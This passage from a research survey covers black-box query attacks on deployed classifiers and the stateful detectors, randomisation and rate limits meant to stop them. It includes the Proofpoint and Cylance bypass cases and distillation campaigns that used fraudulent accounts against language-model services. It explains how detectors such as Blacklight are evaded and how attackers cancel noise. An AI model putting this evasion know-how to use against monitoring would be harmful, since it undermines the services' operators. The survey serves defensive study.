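Nobody has measured on a real platform how much worse a flagged query is for an attacker than an ordinary one. Debenedetti and colleagues estimated the ratio from rules that Meta and Twitter had published by October 2023. Meta restricted an account for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten. Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day and suspended accounts after "repeated violations", which the researchers guessed meant five to ten. They concluded that one flagged query hurts an attacker as much as 1,000 to 10,000 ordinary ones.

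The lower figure fits their assumption that an attack takes a few days. At Twitter's limit, an account that could commit seven violations could make about 1,000 ordinary posts per violation in three days. Reaching 10,000 would take about a month. The full-scan version of HopSkipJump breaks even at 3,300, so whether it is worth using depends on which figure is right.

A fixed penalty for each flagged query is also a simplification. Under Meta's rules, the first six violations bring no posting restriction and the seventh does, so the penalty depends on how many violations an account already has. A platform's penalties don't protect a detector that its maker sells separately. Debenedetti and colleagues tested RayS on a commercial detector of explicit images whose provider charged the same for every query, since customers send it such images in normal use. The full-scan version reduced flagged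 queries from 172 to 79 but increased total queries from 225 to 311.

That test used ordinary 8-bit image files, which round pixel values. Rounding shortens a full scan because there are fewer positions to check, but it also hides small improvements from the attacker. The median change was 32/255, four times the target in the ImageNet tests and large enough to notice. The researchers thought rounding was probably why the change was so large, but they didn't run the same attack on the detector without rounding because the service wouldn't have allowed it.

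Other studies have measured the effect of rounding, but not on the number of flagged queries. *Query Attack by Multi-Identity Surrogates* (2021) tested attacks that use scores. One of them reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy to 10.2 percent with unrounded images, averaging 179 queries per success, but only to 29.0 percent with 8-bit images, averaging 487. In *RoBIC*, Maho, Bonnet and colleagues (2021) call ignoring rounding a mistake and apply rounding throughout their tests of label-only attacks. They report total queries and the size of the change. The flagged-query savings for l2 attacks, including those that take a million extra queries, come from tests with unrounded values and may not hold for image files.

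The number of flagged queries needed to train a surrogate is also unknown. The training set needs examples from both sides of the boundary, and Debenedetti and colleagues left others to count how many the target would flag. They suggested that defenders judge their own systems by how many flagged queries an attacker must make before an attack succeeds.

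## Services that detect repeated probing or randomise their answers

A service can check all the queries it answers for signs of a boundary search and try to stop it. The clearest sign is a run of nearly identical queries. In the toy fraud check, the tenth payment of the binary search differs from the ninth by only about 60 cents and 400 metres. Attacks on image classifiers send long runs of slightly altered copies of one picture, because small changes near the boundary show which way it runs. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) found that consecutive queries in attacks on ImageNet photographs were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than pairs of ordinary photographs.

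Any one of these copies may look harmless, so the service has to compare it with earlier queries. Researchers call this stateful detection. The service turns each query into a fingerprint (a short summary of its content) and acts if the fingerprint closely matches one stored from an earlier query.

### A separate record for each account

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, stored fingerprints of each customer account's queries separately. Each fingerprint is a list of 256 numbers produced by a neural network, which they trained to give similar lists for altered copies of the same picture, such as rotated or brightened ones, and different lists for different pictures. For each new query, the detector finds the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account and averages their distances from the new one. If the average is below a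 threshold, the service closes the account and clears its stored fingerprints. The researchers set the threshold so that 0.1 percent of CIFAR-10's training photographs would raise an alarm if a customer submitted them all in random order.

The Boundary Attack took 14,720 queries on average to fool a CIFAR-10 classifier and triggered 288 alarms. NES, which estimates the slope of the model's scores from the labels of nearby images, took 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377. Every attack eventually succeeded, but the attacker had to be able to keep opening new accounts.

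Both attacks triggered one alarm for every 51 queries. That is the detector's maximum rate, because it needs 50 earlier queries for comparison and starts again after each alarm. Attacks that use fewer queries therefore need fewer accounts. In later tests by Li, Shan and colleagues, HopSkipJump typically took 957 queries on CIFAR-10, which at the same rate would use up about 19 accounts. Whether that deters attackers depends on the price of an account, which is as uncertain as the price of a flagged query.

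Chen, Carlini and Wagner also estimated the cost of avoiding every alarm. Google charged $1.50 per 1,000 image recognition queries in 2019. At that price, and against a detector that stores 10,000 queries per account, the best attack they could design would cost about $1,500 per image, compared with about $20 without the detector.

### One store for all accounts

Blacklight compares each query with those from every account, so switching accounts doesn't help the attacker. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, which has 3,072 colour values, it makes the fingerprint in four steps:

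1. Sort each colour value, from 0 to 255, into a bin 50 levels wide. Most tiny changes disappear at this point.
2. Write the values in one long row and take every run of 20 neighbouring values, which gives 3,053 overlapping runs.
3. Apply a hash function to each run. This turns the run into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same run. The service mixes in a secret value, so outsiders can't calculate the numbers themselves.
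4. Sort the numbers and keep the top 50.

A change that pushes one colour value into a different bin affects at most 20 of the 3,053 runs, so on average fewer than one of the fingerprint's 50 numbers changes. The detector raises an alarm if more than 25 of the 50 match those of a single earlier query.

Fingerprints also make the comparison fast enough to use. Comparing one ImageNet photograph directly with a million earlier ones took 23 minutes, while checking a fingerprint against 100,000 others took a few milliseconds. A million fingerprints take up about 2 GB.

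When Blacklight finds a match, it rejects the query but leaves the account open, so an honest customer flagged by mistake loses one answer. Li, Shan and colleagues also considered sending misleading answers, but decided against it because the service would need much more computation and record-keeping, and might accidentally give an attacker a correct answer.

In tests of five attacks on four image datasets, Blacklight detected every attack before it succeeded. It flagged at least 95 percent of the queries in every attack except the Boundary Attack, usually starting within the first seven queries. For the Boundary Attack, it flagged between 62 and 95 percent, and the first detection took up to 48 queries. False alarms stayed below 0.1 percent on ordinary test images. The table compares the two designs on CIFAR-10, where an attack counts as successful if it finishes within 100,000 queries.

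| Attack | Queries flagged, per-account store | Queries flagged, Blacklight | Attacks that succeed, per-account store | Attacks that succeed, Blacklight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES with scores | 1.8% | 98.4% | 97% | 0% |
| NES with labels | 1.3% | 98.4% | 85% | 0% |
| Boundary Attack | 1.0% | 68.8% | 82% | 0% |
| ECO (uses scores) | 1.8% | 99.6% | 78% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 1.7% | 96.4% | 100% | 0% |

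The per-account detector flags few queries because it clears its store after each alarm. One alarm in 51 queries is a rate of just under 2 percent, so its low figures don't mean that it failed to detect the similarity. The comparison also assumes that new accounts are free, which removes the only penalty this design imposes.

Blacklight's perfect record is a little less impressive on the other datasets, because in seven of the 20 combinations of attack and dataset, fewer than half of the attacks would have finished within 100,000 queries even without a detector.

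### Harmless repetition

Honest customers also send similar pictures. A fixed security camera produces thousands of nearly identical frames, and two people may submit the same popular photograph. If the service keeps one store of past pictures for all customers, an identical copy always matches, no matter who sent the first one.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* tested Blacklight on 100 harmless sequences of 50 successive camera frames. Blacklight flagged all 100 with its CIFAR-10 settings and 96 with its ImageNet settings. Tuning the settings for overall accuracy eliminated the false alarms, but Blacklight then caught only 53 of 100 attacks on CIFAR-10 and 41 of 100 on ImageNet.

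Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, proved that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable. Their simplest model is easiest to follow with a single feature. Each ordinary query lies near its own whole number. The detector rounds every query to the nearest whole number and raises an alarm if an earlier query gave the same result. An ordinary query that strays far enough to round to a neighbour's number counts as a false alarm. The attacker takes an ordinary query and adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation β. If a is the false alarm rate and q is the probability that the noise is larger than 0.5 in either direction, then

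detection rate ≤ 1 − q(1 − a)

For β = 0.5, q is about 32 percent. A detector with a false alarm rate of 1 percent can then catch at most 69 percent of the attacker's queries, and raising that rate to 10 percent lifts the limit only to 71 percent. For β = 0.25, q falls to 4.6 percent and the limit rises to just over 95 percent. In this model, the spacing of the attacker's queries therefore matters much more than the defender's tolerance for false alarms.

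With more features, the published formula's limit on the detection rate becomes too high to be informative. For ten features, β = 0.5 and 1 percent false alarms, the limit is 99.999 percent. Calculating the same probability exactly, using an earlier line of the proof, lowers the limit to about 3 percent. The 3 percent limit applies to a detector that requires all ten rounded values to match, whereas Blacklight requires only about half of its hashes to match.

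The researchers also measured the trade-off on two real detectors, Blacklight and PIHA, using up to a million images from each of two collections. PIHA uses hashes designed to stay the same when a picture changes slightly. With both detectors, catching more attack queries always meant more false alarms. Widely spaced queries were harder to catch, but they gave the attacker a worse estimate of which direction to move in.

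Stricter detection can catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms. When Li, Shan and colleagues lowered the number of matching hashes needed for an alarm from more than 25 to more than 15, Blacklight detected 70 percent of HopSkipJump attacks that allowed unusually large changes, up from 55 percent. The false alarm rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.0 to 0.74 percent. At that rate, a service with a million ordinary queries a day would have 7,400 false alarms a day.

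### Judging a whole sequence

Attackers who adapt their queries to these detectors have defeated them. In response, *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed judging groups of related queries together. Its detector links each new query to the most similar earlier one, if the two are similar enough, and gives the link a weight equal to their similarity. Over time the links form separate groups, and the detector adds up the weights in each group.

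Adding up the similarities within a group of linked queries can expose an attack that a detector might miss by looking at one match at a time. For example, two holiday photographs might have a similarity of 0.6, while 100 attack queries are joined by 99 links of only 0.3 each. Judged by single matches, the photographs look more suspicious, but their total is only 0.6, while the attack's is about 30. A statistical test picks out groups with unusually high totals, and a neural network then examines the shape of each group. Attack queries tend to spread out around one point, then move to another and spread out again, while harmless queries cluster more randomly. Without the neural network, the false alarm rate averaged 5.3 percent in one set of tests.

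Adaptive attackers succeeded 4 percent of the time against this detector, compared with 78 percent against Blacklight and 88 percent against PIHA. On frames from videos of faces, the detector flagged 0.23 percent of harmless queries, while Blacklight flagged 31.68 percent.

This method's weakness is that it has to wait for a group to form. It took about 20 queries on average to detect an attack, compared with about five for Blacklight. Its worst results were against two adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10, which succeeded 20 and 18 percent of the time because they sometimes needed fewer than ten queries. Faster attacks will make this problem worse, and the 2026 attack by Liu and colleagues often takes 36 queries or fewer.

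*Enhancing Stateful Detection* uses the model's own scores to tell attacks from harmless repetition, which the service can do even if it shows customers only labels. A first stage collects similar queries, using a looser threshold than Blacklight's. Once it has at least 15, a second stage tracks the score of one class through the sequence and tests whether earlier values help to predict later ones. In an attack they usually do, because the attacker chooses each query based on previous answers. In a harmless sequence of similar camera frames, the scores should vary without a pattern.

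This detector flagged all 100 attack sequences on each dataset and none of the camera sequences. A camera filming a street as it gets dark might still set off a false alarm, because the fading light could make the scores drift. No adaptive attacker succeeded within 50,000 queries, but the attackers in these 2026 tests may have been less capable than those in earlier work. None of them succeeded against Blacklight on CIFAR-10 either, whereas Li, Zhang and colleagues had measured success rates of 82 and 98 percent for the same two types of attack against Blacklight on that dataset, with a limit of 100,000 queries.

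All these detectors rely on similarity between queries, so they can't detect an attack calculated entirely on a surrogate. They also don't protect against an attacker who will accept any mistake, since even a classifier that is 92 percent accurate gets about one in 13 ordinary pictures wrong, as Chen, Carlini and Wagner point out. However, they can detect the training of a surrogate if the attacker makes new queries by slightly altering old ones, as Papernot's team did. Hooda and colleagues cite a detector called SEAT that can force an attacker to use as many as 65 accounts to copy one model.

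### Choosing between classifiers at random

A defender can also try to make the answers less informative. This is difficult if the service always gives the same answer to the same input because, as Vorobeychik and Li showed, an attacker can copy any filter the defender could learn efficiently. The attacker's task is even easier than the defender's, since some available rule is certain to fit the filter's own answers perfectly, whereas perhaps none separates good mail from bad perfectly. In experiments with Enron emails, the more effective of two learning methods also produced filters that were easier to copy.

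Suppose instead that the defender has two filters and picks one at random for each message. If they disagree on a share Δ of messages, and the defender uses the first with probability p, even the best copy will get a share

Δ × min(p, 1 − p)

of the answers wrong. The attacker can do no better than copy the filter that the defender uses more often.

For example, one filter might misclassify 2 percent of mail and another 6 percent, with the two disagreeing on 7 percent. If the defender always uses the better filter, the attacker can copy it almost perfectly. If the defender tosses a fair coin to choose between them, the copy gets 3.5 percent of answers wrong, but the defender's own error rate rises from 2 to 4 percent. Using the weaker filter a quarter of the time halves both increases, so the copy gets 1.75 percent wrong and the defender 3 percent. Vorobeychik and Li therefore found that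 the best choice is nearly always either to toss a fair coin or to use only the better filter. In their models of attacks, the coin was best against highly targeted attacks, while the better filter was usually best against indiscriminate ones.

Randomising between two filters helps little when both are accurate. Two filters that each misclassify 2 percent of mail can disagree on at most 4 percent, so the error rate of the attacker's copy is at most 2 percent. In the Enron experiments, the benefit faded as the defender trained both filters on more data and they became more alike.

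### Outvoting the noise

A cruder method is to occasionally give a wrong label at random. This can ruin a binary search, because one wrong answer sends it into the wrong half. The attacker can repeat each query and take the majority answer, as Lowd and Meek expected. The table shows what happens in a ten-step search if a two-class service gives the wrong label 10 percent of the time, independently for each query.

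| Times each query is sent | Chance that the majority is wrong | Chance that all ten steps are right | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 35% | 10 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 75% | 30 |
| 5 | 0.86% | 92% | 50 |
| 7 | 0.27% | 97% | 70 |

An attacker can almost cancel out the noise by sending seven times as many queries. The noise hurts honest customers more, because most of them ask only once. A classifier that was 98 percent accurate without noise would give them the right answer only 88 percent of the time. Noise should work better alongside stateful detection, because the identical queries an attacker sends to cancel it out are the easiest to match.

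An attacker who averages many random probes to find the direction of the boundary doesn't need to repeat each probe. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, each wrong answer cancels a right one, so the signal shrinks to 1 − 2ε of its original size. The attacker then needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many probes for an equally good estimate. That is 1.6 times as many when 10 percent of the labels are wrong, 4 times at 25 percent and 25 times at 40 percent.

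*PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) used this relationship to adapt HopSkipJump to noisy classifiers. On MNIST digits, replacing 5 percent of the labels at random increased the median size of HopSkipJump's changes from 0.006 to 0.022 per pixel. Sending every query three times reduced it to 0.007. PopSkipJump estimates the noise as it runs and adjusts the number of probes. Its median stayed at 0.006 with 5 and 10 percent noise. The paper also tests published defences that add noise to each image, crop it at random or randomly switch off parts of the network. These gave almost no protection against an attacker with enough queries, but at high noise levels an attack could take a million queries.

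*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction (2018)* concludes that flipping labels with a constant probability doesn't prevent copying, and that the noise should depend on the input. If a service gives the wrong label more than half the time in some region, an attacker who takes a majority vote of the answers there will get the wrong label. But the service will also mislead honest customers whose inputs fall in that region.

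### Hidden scores and rate limits

Returning only labels makes attacks slower, but how much slower depends on which attacks are compared. The next table gives the median number of queries for targeted attacks in the tests by Li, Shan and colleagues with no detector.

| Dataset | NES, scores | NES, labels only | ECO, scores | HopSkipJump, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,961 | 6,447 | 760 | 957 |
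| Traffic signs | 24,829 | Over 100,000 | 2,994 | 3,968 |
| ImageNet | 10,213 | Over 100,000 | 3,066 | 12,625 |

For NES, hiding the scores more than tripled the number of queries on CIFAR-10 and increased it at least tenfold on ImageNet. A determined attacker would switch to a method designed for labels, such as HopSkipJump, which took only 26 percent more queries than ECO on CIFAR-10 and about four times as many on ImageNet. This comparison is rough because ECO limits changes in the l-infinity norm and HopSkipJump in the l2 norm. Hiding scores can do more to hinder copying. It increased the number of queries twentyfold for Tramèr's two-class logistic regression models.

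Rate limits hinder an attack only if they are low compared with the number of queries it needs. In 2019, Google's image recognition service allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute, according to Chen, Carlini and Wagner. At that rate, HopSkipJump's 12,625 queries on ImageNet would take seven minutes. Under a limit of 2,400 a day, like the one Twitter set for posts, they would take more than five days, but that limit would barely slow an attack that needs 36 queries.

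Even Google's generous limit would be a serious obstacle to recovering a whole network. The 5.3 billion queries that Ito and colleagues used for a four-layer network would take one account about five and a half years. An attacker with 100 accounts could finish in three weeks, so the limit has to cover all of an attacker's accounts combined. A service that counts queries by account can't enforce that.

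## Probing of commercial products outside the laboratory

Most of the attacks described so far targeted models that researchers had trained themselves or uploaded to a hosting service. In 2019, two teams studied security products that businesses were already using. Both products revealed numerical scores that helped the researchers get past them, but only one team relied mainly on the product's outputs.

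### Proofpoint's spam scores

Proofpoint sells a filter that checks email before it reaches a company's own mail server. The filter added its spam scores to each message's header, a block of technical information that mail programs normally hide. The scores were meant for customers, but outsiders could see them if a customer hadn't set the filter to reject mail for non-existent addresses. The customer's mail server could then return such mail to the sender in a bounce message, with the scores still attached. Graham-Cumming had warned about bounce messages in 2006, and these revealed the filter's scores as well as whether a message had arrived.

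*Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019), code released with a conference talk, contains collections of scored emails and trains a copy of Proofpoint's scoring model on them. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion* reproduces a case record from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, which reports that the researchers then used the copy to write malicious emails that the live system didn't detect. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, lists the affected versions as those up to September 8, 2019.

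Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) accepts that researchers could copy an interim score from its MLX spam engine, but disputes how much an attacker would gain. The product didn't use that score directly to block mail, and most customers also had a newer engine that updated its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient. Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes, and other parts of its software looked for malware. The company rated the flaw 3.7 out of 10, with a minor loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity, treating it as an information leak rather than a way to get harmful mail delivered.

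These objections make the copy less useful, but it still has some value. Someone who knows how words affect an interim score knows which changes are likely to help, much like an attacker whose substitute has roughly the right gradient. But they don't know where the whole product's boundary lies, and it may differ between recipients. Frequent rule updates would make the copy out of date only if they changed the weights the copy had learned, and Proofpoint didn't disclose how often it retrained MLX.

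Proofpoint advised customers to reject mail for invalid addresses at the filter, which stops the bounces. It said customers could also remove the scores from the headers without making the product less effective.

This case is closer to black-box probing than the other 2019 case, since the researchers learned about the model from its answers. But it resembles training a substitute model more than searching along the decision boundary. Nothing in NIST's record or Proofpoint's response suggests that the researchers deliberately chose messages near the point where the label changes.

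### Cylance's malware detector

Cylance, a company owned by BlackBerry, sold antivirus software that used a neural network to classify program files as malicious or harmless. The network ran on the customer's computer. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how two researchers at the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber found that the product's detailed logs included a score for each file, from −1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (most harmless). Anyone with a copy of the software could therefore test files and read their scores. Monitoring queries does not prevent this, because the software scores the files on the attacker's machine.

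The researchers could use the scores to measure progress, but they learned most from inspecting the software. They studied Cylance's patents and public talks, took the program apart and recovered the model. The model turned each file into 7,000 features, which passed through two layers of 256 values each to produce a single score. By that description, it had about 1.86 million weights, roughly twice as many as the CIFAR-10 network that Carlini and colleagues tried to recover from labels. Skylight got the weights without querying the model because Cylance shipped them with the product.

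Many of the features the model used were easy to change without affecting what a program does, and the model gave too much weight to some that were typical of one legitimate program. The researchers could make the product accept malicious files by adding those features to them. One hacking tool's score rose from −852 to +999. The method worked on all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 and on 88.5 percent of a set of 384 malicious files.

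Other reports give different success rates. SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* gives over 83 percent for the 384 files, which may refer to an earlier version of the change. In *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, put the reported rate at about 85 percent but added that Cylance's own tests had found only 50 percent. CERT/CC judged that an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

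Cylance denied that this was a universal bypass and told SecurityWeek that the method could get past one of the product's anti-malware components "in certain circumstances". Skylight had anticipated this objection. It had run altered files on machines protected by Cylance, and no other component stopped them. That is good evidence about the files and settings Skylight tested, though it doesn't show that every installation would have failed.

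Cylance released a fix within three days of Skylight's publication. The fix added checks for manipulated features, changed the model to detect when a few features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. CERT/CC expected it to stop the published version of the attack and make similar ones harder to find, but thought attackers could almost certainly still tamper with the remaining features. Cylance said the flaw was fully fixed. In September 2019, however, Skylight wrote that the bypass still worked on the home edition and that it had been unable to check the business edition.

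SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reports that the analysis, the bypass and the write-up took about a week. A black-box attacker might eventually have found the same weakness by altering files and watching the score, but the search would probably have taken much longer, with thousands of features to try and no knowledge of which ones mattered. The Cylance case is therefore weak evidence that boundary probing is effective, and better evidence that an attacker who can examine the software's internals will do that first.

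### What real attackers have done

Both 2019 cases were demonstrations by researchers. MITRE classes both as exercises in its records, one of which is reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection*. Confirmed attacks by criminals look much simpler than these demonstrations.

In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, according to NIST. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures and videos of someone else to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently. US prosecutors later said that a New Jersey man had used wigs to get fake driver's licences past the service's face recognition, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. These people may have tried several disguises before one worked, but NIST describes no organised search for the model's decision boundary.

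Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argued that such simple tactics are typical and that this is why security practitioners have not prioritised defences against adversarial examples. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples or gradient calculations. They also obtained data from a security company whose deep learning system looks for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords.

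When this detector can't classify a page with confidence, it sends the page to human analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues counted about 9,000 such pages in July 2022, although NIST's account of the study gives 4,600. Most were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, whose makers had cropped, masked or blurred images. None appeared to come from an optimisation algorithm.

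This is the best available evidence about attackers' habits, but the sample leaves out the most successful attacks. If an attacker had pushed a page well past the boundary, the detector would have confidently accepted it and no analyst would have seen it. Analysts also can't tell from a finished page how many versions its maker tried first. Someone could find the right amount of blurring by guessing or after 200 tests. The incident database has a similar gap, because a victim has to notice an attack and understand how it worked before anyone can record it.

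An attacker can also probe a model without computing gradients. RayS and the Boundary Attack, for example, need none from the target. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that, for malware, an attacker could replace gradients with automated trial and error. The evidence fits attackers who test a few variations by hand and stop when one works. It gives little reason to think that they use thousands of queries to measure the boundary's direction, but it can't rule that out. Apruzzese and colleagues wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" in answer to whether real attackers compute gradients.

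### Why attackers might not bother

A 2021 contest suggests one reason for attackers to prefer simple methods. Participants had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608. Apruzzese and colleagues found that both had relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last, so an attacker who values time more than queries might prefer the third-placed team's approach.

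Research papers rarely measure this trade-off. Apruzzese and colleagues examined the 88 papers on attacks against machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none included the cost of people's work. Most of these attack papers counted queries instead, which covers only part of what a real attacker would consider.

Many systems are also harder to query than a hosted image classifier. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, and the first ones are designed to stop large-scale attacks, including those that depend on many queries. The system combines the results of different layers and doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer can't easily tell which layer blocked a message or which change affected the result. Because the decision depends on the whole system, a perfect copy of one model would describe only part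 of the boundary that matters to the spammer.

Systems that look for intruders in network traffic may give outsiders no feedback. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that this makes gradient-based attacks impractical, and that attackers are better off making simple changes without feedback. It repeats Apruzzese's finding that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients. This shows that the view was still current in 2026, but it isn't based on a new search for incidents.

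### How the official catalogues classify probing

NIST counts query access among six capabilities an attacker may have. Attackers can use it to evade a model, steal it or reveal its training data, so a defender who sees a suspicious series of queries can't be sure what the attacker wants. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical because they use interfaces already open to normal users, but it acknowledges that many of the evasion attacks it covers have appeared only in research settings.

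MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that MITRE still updates, describes preparation in more detail. Its reconnaissance category covers gathering information to plan an attack, which can be as simple as reading a company's research papers or website. Skylight's study of patents and talks fits this description. Other entries cover what an attacker can learn by querying a model.

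ATLAS also labels each technique by how far it has progressed. "Feasible" means the technique works in research, "demonstrated" means someone has shown it on a realistic system, and "realized" means a real attacker has used it. The table gives some of the labels in the July 2026 version.

| Technique | Label |
|---|---|
| Identifying the general type of model | Feasible |
| Finding out which classes a model can output | Demonstrated |
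| Training a copy on the target's answers to prepare an attack | Demonstrated |
| Using queries to optimise an adversarial example | Demonstrated |
| Testing that an attack works before using it | Demonstrated |
| Altering an input by hand, including by trial and error | Realized |
| Evading a model by any method | Realized |
| Copying a model in order to steal it | Realized |

The ATLAS labels are broadly consistent with the findings of Apruzzese and colleagues. Real attackers have altered inputs by hand, while optimisation through queries remains at the demonstration stage. ATLAS also labels active scanning "realized", but that entry covers activities such as looking for open network ports or sending emails to see whether an AI agent replies, so it isn't evidence of boundary probing.

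Criminals may already have used some techniques labeled "demonstrated." The spammers behind Cutwail, for example, tested their messages before sending them in bulk, which looks much like testing an attack on a model in advance, at least if the filters used machine learning.

The two ATLAS entries on copying a model describe nearly the same procedure, but only the one for theft is labeled "realized". ATLAS therefore records real attackers copying models for their commercial value, but not yet to plan an evasion attack.

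### Mass querying of language models

The largest reported querying campaigns targeted language models, which generate text instead of choosing a label. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude: over 13 million by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and over 150,000 by DeepSeek. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' outputs.

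Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It resembles training a substitute, but the copier wants a model that performs well on useful tasks such as coding, so it doesn't matter where the original changes its answer, and there is no reason to reproduce its mistakes. The campaigns that Anthropic describes requested high-quality answers to many tasks within a few valuable areas, rather than sending near-copies of one input. Each answer can be a long text, which contains far more training material than a hard label. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, whereas an attacker mapping a boundary would have had to start again.

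Testing a language model's safety filters to learn which requests they block is closer to boundary probing.

The campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account, so only a very strict limit on each account would have stopped them. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. The company says it now looks for coordinated activity across accounts, much as Blacklight compares queries from all customers. An attacker with the same resources could easily afford any of the image attacks described earlier if the target charged the same for every query. But recovering even the four-layer network that Ito and colleagues copied would take about 330 times as many queries as all three campaigns combined.

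Anthropic based its accusations on internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. It said it had traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. The evidence is detailed, but it comes from a competitor of the accused companies, none of which had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story. ATLAS lists the use of resellers for such campaigns as "realized", but its entry cites Anthropic's report, so it isn't independent confirmation.
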